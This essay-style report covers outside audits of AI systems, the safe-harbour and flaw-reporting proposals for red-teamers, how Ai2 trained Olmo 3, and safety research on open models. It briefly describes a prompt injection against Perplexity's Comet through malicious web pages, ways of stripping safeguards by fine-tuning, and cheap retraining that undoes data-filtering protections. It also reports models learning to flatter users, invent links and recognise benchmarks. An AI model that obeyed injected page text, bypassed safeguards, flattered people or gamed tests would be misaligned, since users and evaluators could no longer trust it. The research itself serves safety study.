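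A blank entry does not prove a safeguard is missing, because the researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin, and a company may test its product without publishing the results. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four developers offered substantive comments.

The team also relied on documents and did not test how the agents behaved. It found no safety evaluation for Comet, a Perplexity browser that can act for its user. Security researchers who examined the product itself found in 2025 that an attacker could give Comet commands through text on a malicious web page, a technique known as prompt injection.

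### Testing through the public interface

Many audits of this kind work by comparison. To see whether a chatbot treats job applicants differently by sex, for instance, a researcher can submit the same application many times, changing only the name, and count the rejections. If the chatbot rejects about 10% of applicants and the researcher sends 500 applications under men's names and 500 under women's, a gap of less than four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Shrinking that margin to one point would take about 7,000 applications for each sex. Detecting small biases therefore takes many applications, which is expensive when the researcher pays for every reply.

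Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list flaws that outsiders have found in released models. They include safeguards that fail in languages with little training text, and ways to remove safeguards through the tools that companies offer for customising models. (Red teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.)

Testers can't tell from the interface what caused a result. When a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have declined, a separate filter may have caught the prompt, or the website may have cut off the reply. Companies can also change or withdraw a model without warning. Suppose a researcher gets harmful answers to 10% of a set of prompts in January and 4% in March. The company may have made the model safer, or it may have blocked only the prompts that the researcher published, so that similar prompts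 still get harmful answers as often as before.

### Account bans and the proposed safe harbour

Testers also risk violating companies' terms of service. To find out whether a model will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask for it, which the terms generally forbid. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, who was investigating whether its image generator copied copyrighted work. Suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

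The authors drew largely on their own and their colleagues' experience, and withheld most details to protect researchers' identities. Their evidence shows that bans happened but not how often. Even rare bans can deter researchers, who may need their accounts for other projects.

American law adds to the risk, because a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and usually keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. Some companies already made a similar promise for conventional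 security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, and the proposal would take away that sole discretion.

A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process, preferably with independent reviewers.

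Criminals might pose as researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because it depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Protecting accounts is harder because a company has to decide quickly whether dangerous requests are research. Advance approval would help, but it could exclude researchers without an institution, such as Southen. Neither commitment would protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so testing whether an image generator produces illegal pictures would remain risky unless governments act.

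### Reporting flaws, and who has adopted the proposals

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. The same flaw may affect several companies' models, so reporting it only to one company leaves the others' users exposed, while publishing it immediately helps attackers. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a proposal from 34 authors in machine learning, law, security and other fields. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* sets out the proposal's main measures: report forms that help companies judge quickly how urgent a flaw is, bug bounty programmes that pay people for finding flaws, and centres that pass on reports affecting many developers.

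Companies have taken up parts of these ideas. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the exact scope of the protection remained unclear. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets endorsed the reporting plan on behalf of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and could gain business from the plan. Staufer and colleagues found bug bounties or similar reporting programmes for 18 of the 30 agents they studied. But many such programmes predate the proposals and may cover only conventional security faults.

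The 2025 transparency index includes indicators on bug bounties, flaw reporting and companies' policies on suing researchers. IBM earned every point in that part of the index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. A company can earn the point on lawsuits by disclosing its policy, so the point does not prove that researchers are protected from lawsuits.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the original proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving confidential user data alone. Wan and colleagues report that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer signed the whole code and xAI signed part of it, while Meta did not sign. The promise covers only models the EU regards as posing systemic risks, and companies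 can comply with the law in other ways.

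## How a fully open language model is built

Testing a chatbot through its interface shows how it behaves, but not how training produced that behavior. Its weights reveal little more, and Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls them "a shallow snapshot" of the training process.

Ai2 also publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its Olmo models. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameter versions. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. The figures below are for the larger model unless stated otherwise.

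### Collecting and cleaning the text

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam, adult sites, text in languages other than English, and pages full of symbols or repetition, which left about 38.7 billion.

Many of these documents were copies. Ai2 first deleted exact duplicates, which cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents. It then looked for near-duplicates, such as the same article under a different header, and kept the most recent version of each, leaving 9.8 billion. Finally, it searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, many of them page headers and footers, and removed 14% of the remaining text. This left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number.

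Once the accidental copies were gone, Ai2 could choose which documents to repeat. A classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. In one example, the researchers dropped the worst 40% of a topic and included the best 5% seven times. To balance the topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the scores to predict the best mixture, which leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software.

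Ai2 also collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and kept 108 million. Its crawler followed robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website, and did not bypass paywalls. Ai2 used language models to screen the PDFs for personal information. The screening had to account for the type of document, since a name and employer are normal on a research paper but not on a bank statement.

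The final mixture had 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from PDFs and 7% from computer code. Publishing the data does not establish whether Ai2 had the right to use all of it, because a crawler can obey robots.txt without having the author's permission.

### From pretraining to long documents

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens.

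Midtraining continued the same process on a smaller and better set of text. About half of this set was mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, much of it written by other language models. It also contained examples of step-by-step reasoning. Ai2 ran this stage twice on 100 billion tokens and averaged the two sets of weights. The model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and its score on code from 29.8 to 39.7, although midtraining supplied less than 4% of the tokens used in training up to that point.

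The next stage trained the model to handle up to 65,536 tokens at once, eight times as many as before. Only about a third of the training text in this stage came from long documents, because a larger share made the model worse at short tasks. Even so, the mathematics score fell back to about 61.

Ai2 searched the data used in these later stages for benchmark questions and removed the ones it found. These included a complete copy of GSM8K, the set of school word problems, but the model scored higher on GSM8K after Ai2 removed it. Contamination therefore does not always inflate a result, possibly because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. On some reading tests, removing the leaked questions did lower the scores. Ai2 did not clean the main pretraining text in the same way because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

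| Stage | Material | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | 512 for each run | About 1.5 days |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 | About a day |
| Supervised examples | 2.25 million examples | 256 for each of four runs | About two days |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | 64 for each run | 18 hours of training, spread over several days |
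| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | 224 | About 5 days, then 21 more for Olmo 3.1 |

*Figures for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, from Ettinger and colleagues. GPUs are the processors used to train AI models, in this case Nvidia's H100. Times for the first three stages include restarts or checks.*

Training and evaluating the first finished model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $2.75 million. The extra 21 days for Olmo 3.1, an improved version released in December 2025, would add about $226,000 at the same price. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe.

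### Examples and preferences

The first three stages produce a base model, which continues text but is not yet good at following instructions. Ai2 trained several versions from it. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. For RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model so that researchers can study that stage on its own.

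Ai2 first trained Think on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Other models, notably DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, generated many of these examples. Where possible, Ai2 checked the answers automatically, for instance by running code against tests.

For preference training, Ai2 gave the same prompts to a strong model and a weak one, the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. It then trained Olmo to prefer the strong model's answer. The method, direct preference optimisation, uses this quantity:

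m = β[(1/|c|) log(P(c)/P₀(c)) − (1/|r|) log(P(r)/P₀(r))]

Here, c is the chosen answer, r is the rejected one, and |c| and |r| are their lengths in tokens. P is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. The constant β, which Ai2 set to 5, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Training increases log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and m grows when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating.

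The weak answers were essential. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further training to imitate the strong answers lowered that average to 64.5, while training on pairs of strong and weak answers raised it to 72.9. Apparently, a model can still learn from the difference between good and bad answers when imitating good ones no longer helps.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

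In the last stage, the model generates answers to problems and a program checks them. Ai2 popularised this approach with Tülu 3, its 2024 release of open data, code and instructions for post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 used it for the previous Olmo generation.

A checker gives a mathematics answer a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. For code, it runs tests. For instructions such as a word limit, it checks whether the answer meets every requirement. Although the whole set is called "verifiable", about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, which has no such check, so another language model graded those answers between 0 and 1.

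Olmo writes eight answers to each problem. Suppose two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean:

- each correct answer: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each wrong answer: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the six wrong answers less likely. The advantages add up to zero, so the model learns only from how its answers compare with one another.

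The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Olmo 3 leaves out this step.

| Correct answers out of eight | Olmo 3: correct / wrong | Standard GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
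| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 |

*Advantages calculated from the two formulas.*

Dividing gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Under Olmo's rule, a lone correct answer counts 1.75 times as much as a correct answer to a problem the model solves half the time, compared with 2.65 times as much under the standard rule.

Ettinger and colleagues made several other changes, most of which they took from earlier work by other groups:

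- **Uninformative problems:** If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Olmo's system discards such groups and keeps generating answers until it has a full batch of useful ones.
- **Length:** Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer separately. A token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000, which makes rambling cheap. Olmo averages over all the tokens in the batch.
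- **Size of each change:** A limit stops the training from rewarding a very large change in a token's probability. Olmo allows a rise of 27.2% and a fall of 20%. If a token in a correct answer starts with a probability of 10%, there is no further reward for pushing it above 12.72%.
- **Distance from the starting model:** GRPO normally penalises the model for drifting away from where it began. Olmo has no such penalty.
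- **Differences between programs:** The software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, so Olmo applies a correction.

Writing the answers takes far more computing power than training the model on them. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Ai2 used 160 GPUs to write them and 64 to update the model. Even then, the update GPUs were idle 75% of the time. One of the most useful improvements was sending new weights to the writing GPUs without stopping them, which more than doubled their speed.

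Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 after supervised training to 70.7 after preference training and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. The longer run for Olmo 3.1 raised the score to 78.1, and scores had not levelled off when Ai2 ran short of computing power. But the longer run lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 74.2 to 69.1.

### How Olmo 3 compares with open-weight models

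| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking | DeepSeek R1 distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
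| GPQA (hard science questions) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 61.8 |

*Scores from Ettinger and colleagues, who tested all the models themselves. A second table in their paper gives Olmo 56.7 on GPQA.*

Across the paper's 16 main benchmarks, Olmo 3.1 Think averages 75.9, Qwen 3 averages 75.1 and the newer Qwen 3 VL averages 77.8. Without IFBench, though, Qwen 3 leads Olmo 77.6 to 76.5. Ai2 trained Olmo on instructions similar to those in IFBench, though not on the test's own, so its score there is better evidence of one skill than of general ability. Olmo is about level with Qwen 3 in mathematics and clearly behind it in science knowledge. Lambert, who worked on the model, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the original Think models were within one or two points of their Qwen 3 counterparts overall.

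Ai2 emphasises that Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. This is impressive, but the count excludes the tokens used to train the models whose answers were used to train Olmo. One of those models was Qwen 3 itself, which also graded Olmo's chat answers during reinforcement learning.

Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think on MMLU (84.3 to 77.8) and GPQA (56.2 to 46.2), but lower on AIME 2025 (58.9 to 64.6). Nvidia also publishes its Nemotron datasets, and Ai2 used question-and-answer pairs, reasoning examples and programming problems from them in developing Olmo.

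### What the release contains

Alibaba released the finished Qwen 3 32B but not the base model it was built from or the training data. Ai2 released its base models, checkpoints from each stage, training code, logs and evaluation software. It also released the text it trained on and the larger pool of about 9 trillion tokens from which it selected that text. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, lists Olmo's base weights, final weights and training code as available and praises the paper's detail.

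Publishing the training data lets researchers test explanations they could otherwise only guess at. Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' mathematics scores even when the rewards were random. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning drew out memorised test answers, but outsiders cannot check this without Qwen's training data. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the experiment on an Olmo base model, after removing known overlaps between its training data and the tests, and its scores stayed flat or fell. This supports the explanation, although it doesn't prove that Qwen's data was contaminated.

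Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output with text in its training data. A match shows only that the training data contained similar words, so Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), overstates the tool's use by presenting it as a way to see why a model answered as it did. Tracing also stops at the training examples written by other companies' models. Users can read the examples that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Olmo, but they can't trace them further because R1's own training data isn't public.

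Licences also vary. Ai2 released the first OLMo models and code in 2024 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but released the data under a separate licence of its own, as Interconnects noted at the time. Ai2 now says that people can download all the Olmo 3 datasets without licence restrictions. The Olmo 3 models still use Apache 2.0, though Ai2 says they are intended for research and education under its responsible use guidelines.

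Other developers' licences affected how Ai2 built the data. SwallowMath, a set of mathematics pages rewritten with Meta's Llama models, had worked well in tests, but the Llama licence added restrictions. Ai2 therefore made its own version with Qwen 3, and this version raised scores slightly more than the original.

### Other fully open models

BLOOM (2022) was an early attempt to build a very large model in public. More than a thousand researchers took part in the BigScience project, which trained the 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BLOOM covered 46 human languages. Its licence let people use and adapt the model but banned a list of harmful uses, so it was less permissive than Apache 2.0.

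EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 so that researchers could compare how models of different sizes learned the same thing. Its models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints saved for each. The training text, called the Pile, included a large collection of pirated books, which a group following current data rules would be unlikely to use.

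Pythia soon fell behind as a chatbot or problem solver, partly because it was trained on so little text. *Dolma* (2024) compared a Pythia model with a model of about a billion parameters that Ai2 had trained to test its first large dataset. Ai2's model, trained on nearly ten times as many tokens, scored 62.5 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the Pythia model scored 44.7.

ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. Its data policy was the strictest of the recent large models. If a website had blocked AI crawlers, the universities removed its pages even from archives made before the block. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages.

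Stanford's CRFM leads Marin, which uses Google's TPU chips. Marin's researchers plan and discuss experiments in public, so outsiders can follow the failures as well as the successes. K2-V2 comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

| Base model | Developer | Training tokens | Mathematics | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | About 6 trillion | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
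| Marin 32B | Stanford | 6.5 trillion | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 15 trillion | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | MBZUAI | 15 trillion | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |

*Average scores on groups of benchmarks, from Ettinger and colleagues. The K2-V2 results are for a version uploaded in January 2026, after Olmo 3's release.*

Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3 the strongest family of fully open base models. Their results support this among models with 32 billion parameters, but K2-V2, which is more than twice as large, scores much higher in mathematics and about the same in code. For comparison, the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B, from 2024, scored 64.7 in mathematics, 48.3 in code and 82.2 on science questions.

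The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Apertus 70B took more than five times as much as Olmo 3 32B. Its lower scores suggest that the choice of data matters at least as much as the amount of computation. But the tests are mostly in English and concentrate on mathematics, code and general knowledge, so the scores barely reflect Apertus's many languages and don't reflect its developers' respect for the wishes of website owners.

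### Olmo since 2025, and the remaining gap

In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and requires a lot of computation for long texts. Olmo Hybrid replaces some of its attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that attention is better at recalling exact details, while recurrent layers track changes more efficiently.

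Other developers were already building hybrid models, but researchers disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. According to Dear Hueman, a news site, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. One benchmark is limited evidence, but Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* also reports controlled comparisons in which hybrids learned more from each token. Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid's base model, the versions after supervised and preference training, checkpoints, and code.

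On 30 November 2026, Ai2 introduced Olmicro, five hybrid models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 presents them as a modern replacement for Pythia. All five share a design and training recipe, and researchers can take a checkpoint from the middle of training and continue training it differently. The models are so small that they will not compete with Qwen, but far more university groups can afford to run experiments on them.

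It is unclear whether Ai2 will train another large language model from scratch. After the release of Olmo 3, Lambert said the team's plans included scaling up and building mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A year later, the Olmicro announcement also promised research agents and a multimodal model, but no successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo.

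At the end of 2025, fully open models were at least seven months behind open-weight models of the same size. Qwen 3 32B came out in April 2025, and Olmo 3.1 roughly matched it in December, but Qwen 3 VL was already ahead by then. Some delay was unavoidable with this method because Olmo 3 was trained on answers from Qwen 3. Fully open models were even further behind the best open-weight models of any size. DeepSeek V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. The gap has probably grown since then, because Chinese companies released stronger open-weight models throughout 2026, while Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro were built to answer research questions.

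## What open models reveal about safety, and the risks of releasing them

Fully open models lag behind the best open-weight ones, but they allow experiments that weights alone do not. Checkpoints let researchers see when during training a behaviour appeared, and the training data lets them look for the text that produced it. If they also have the code and enough computing power, they can remove that text, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour still appears.

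*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) used Olmo 2 checkpoints to study performance on false-belief tasks, which test whether a model can follow a story in which someone believes something untrue. The models did no better than chance until they had been trained on 12.5% of their pretraining data. Because Ai2 publishes that data, the researchers could also confirm that it did not contain the test stories.

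*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) compares the post-training stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Safety-related values grew stronger during supervised training on example answers, then weaker during preference training. Testing only the finished model would have missed this reversal.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour to its source

Goodfire, the interpretability company, found a similar reversal in Olmo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised training, but after preference training it complied much more often if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

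Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces the change to Ai2's preference data, which consists of pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The researchers took 150 requests that the model had refused before preference training and answered afterwards. For each one, they fed both replies through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. Averaging the results gave a list of numbers, b, that represents the change in behaviour. They then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's in each training pair, which gave a similar list, d, and compared the two:

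similarity = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour, and a score near −1 means it pushes the model away from it. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

To check that these pairs were responsible, the researchers removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training. Harmful answers to 120 separate prompts fell by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs, rather than removing them, cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The dataset's answers came from twenty language models, and leaving out the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%.

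Ai2's November 2026 list of independent research using its open releases includes a later Goodfire study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that often match recognisable concepts, to look for features that were more common in accepted answers than in rejected ones. Across the whole dataset, their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed during training. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%.

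Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* examined Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3. Models trained on Dolci learned to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions, to invent links when asked about sensitive subjects, and to recognise which benchmark a question came from. They also became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which the paper gives as an example of a behaviour that nobody would think to test for. Bhalla and colleagues were better at predicting these behaviours than at preventing them. Their best corrections reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant.

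They had more success with refusals of harmful requests, which preference training had weakened in four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The most consistent remedy changed the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here, r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses a concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. A positive λ discourages the concept, and a negative λ encourages it, which is useful for concepts such as refusing a dangerous request.

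Ai2 (2026) presents the study as an example of debugging Olmo, but most of the analysis used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Ai2's data. The open dataset therefore mattered more than the open model. Independent tests are also important because Goodfire is building the method into a product.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested several methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, including one inspired by Goodfire's, on Olmo's supervised training data. They trained a low-cost version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these behaviours, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are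 valid", yet the model used it just as often after the filtering.

Refusal was the exception, because filtering reduced it and training on coding problems alone did not produce it, though that training brought out the other behaviours to some degree. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned to act like a typical assistant during midtraining, so almost any chat data would bring out the associated habits.

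Their methods did work when they added the cause themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. When they removed 6,000 examples chosen by a language model, nearly all of them risky advice, the rate fell to zero. Tracing seems to work well when a small, distinct part of the data causes a behaviour, and poorly when the cause is spread across the whole dataset. The experiment used only 1% of the supervised data and adjusted a small set of added weights, so full training might give different results.

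### Tracing an ability to kinds of text

Ai2's list also includes *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Georgia Tech of which kinds of pretraining text support social reasoning in Olmo 3 7B. The researchers sorted most of the model's 1.26 billion unique pretraining documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled about 5.68 million documents.

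The team estimated each document's gradient, the direction in which training on that document would change the model's weights, and compared it with the gradients for benchmark questions. If a document's gradient points the same way as a question's, the document probably helped the model answer that question. Scores for single documents are too noisy to trust, so the team averaged them within each category. The study took about 37,000 GPU-hours, which many university groups could not afford.

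Social reasoning relied on different text from the other abilities. The patterns of influence across the categories for science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another, but only 0.06 to 0.22 with the pattern for social reasoning. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), social reasoning drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads.

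The team then used unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget something. For each topic, they made Olmo forget either the most influential documents or a random set, and compared the damage from each.

| Benchmark | Extra loss from forgetting influential text (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
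| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

*Median differences in accuracy over 72 comparisons, from Matlin and colleagues. A negative figure means that forgetting random text did more damage.*

The test supports the method for social reasoning but not for the other three. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for training a model without the text. According to Ai2, research by Saarland University and Mila on an earlier Olmo model found that facts were harder to erase the more often they appeared in the training data.

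### Filtering out hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about hazardous biology from the training data would protect an open-weight model even after someone retrained it. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models from scratch without that text.

The data filtering had two steps. A program first searched for words on a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small language model could then check which of the rest were really about hazardous topics. These checks took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

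All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The comparisons included:

- **Unfiltered:** a model trained on all the data.
- **Strong filter:** a model trained without any document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final stage.
- **Weak filter:** a model with the same pretraining filter, but with the small language model checking flagged documents in the final stage, where it removed only about 5%.
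- **Circuit breaking:** models with a safeguard added after pretraining, which disrupts the activations that harmful text produces. One version also trained against deliberate interference with the model's activations.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives.

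On that second version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on the multiple-choice version. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading, though such tests might miss subtler effects of removing so many documents.

The main advantage of filtering was durability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of related text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking also weakened quickly when the team retrained models on unrelated text, so a user could damage it by accident. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores.

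Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder to get answers this way, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination withstood both retraining and a prompt that contained the answer.

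Filtering also appears to work less well for tendencies than for knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness from many sources, whereas specific scientific facts come from few documents. Rosser and Lee's results mostly fit this explanation, except that they could filter refusal, which is a tendency.

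### Challenges from 2026

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. They argue that getting good data would be a greater obstacle than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing time. If they are right, the protection depends almost entirely on how hard it is to get the data and expertise.

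Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested filtering on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Scientists use these models to predict how mutations affect a protein. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But retroviruses accounted for most of the effect, and they were the only family of viruses for which the researchers could be confident that the largest filtered model had become worse at predicting mutations. Further training restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

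In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) of the Swiss university EPFL tried to make filtering more durable. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

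| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

*Millions of tokens of medical text needed to match an unfiltered model, from Glarou and Jaggi. The largest model used a weaker suppression setting.*

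Suppression helped more as models grew, but the largest model still caught up after training on only about 0.01% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist questions, so their token counts are not directly comparable. A model may learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns difficult facts. The added suppression also somewhat weakened the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

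### From small models to frontier models

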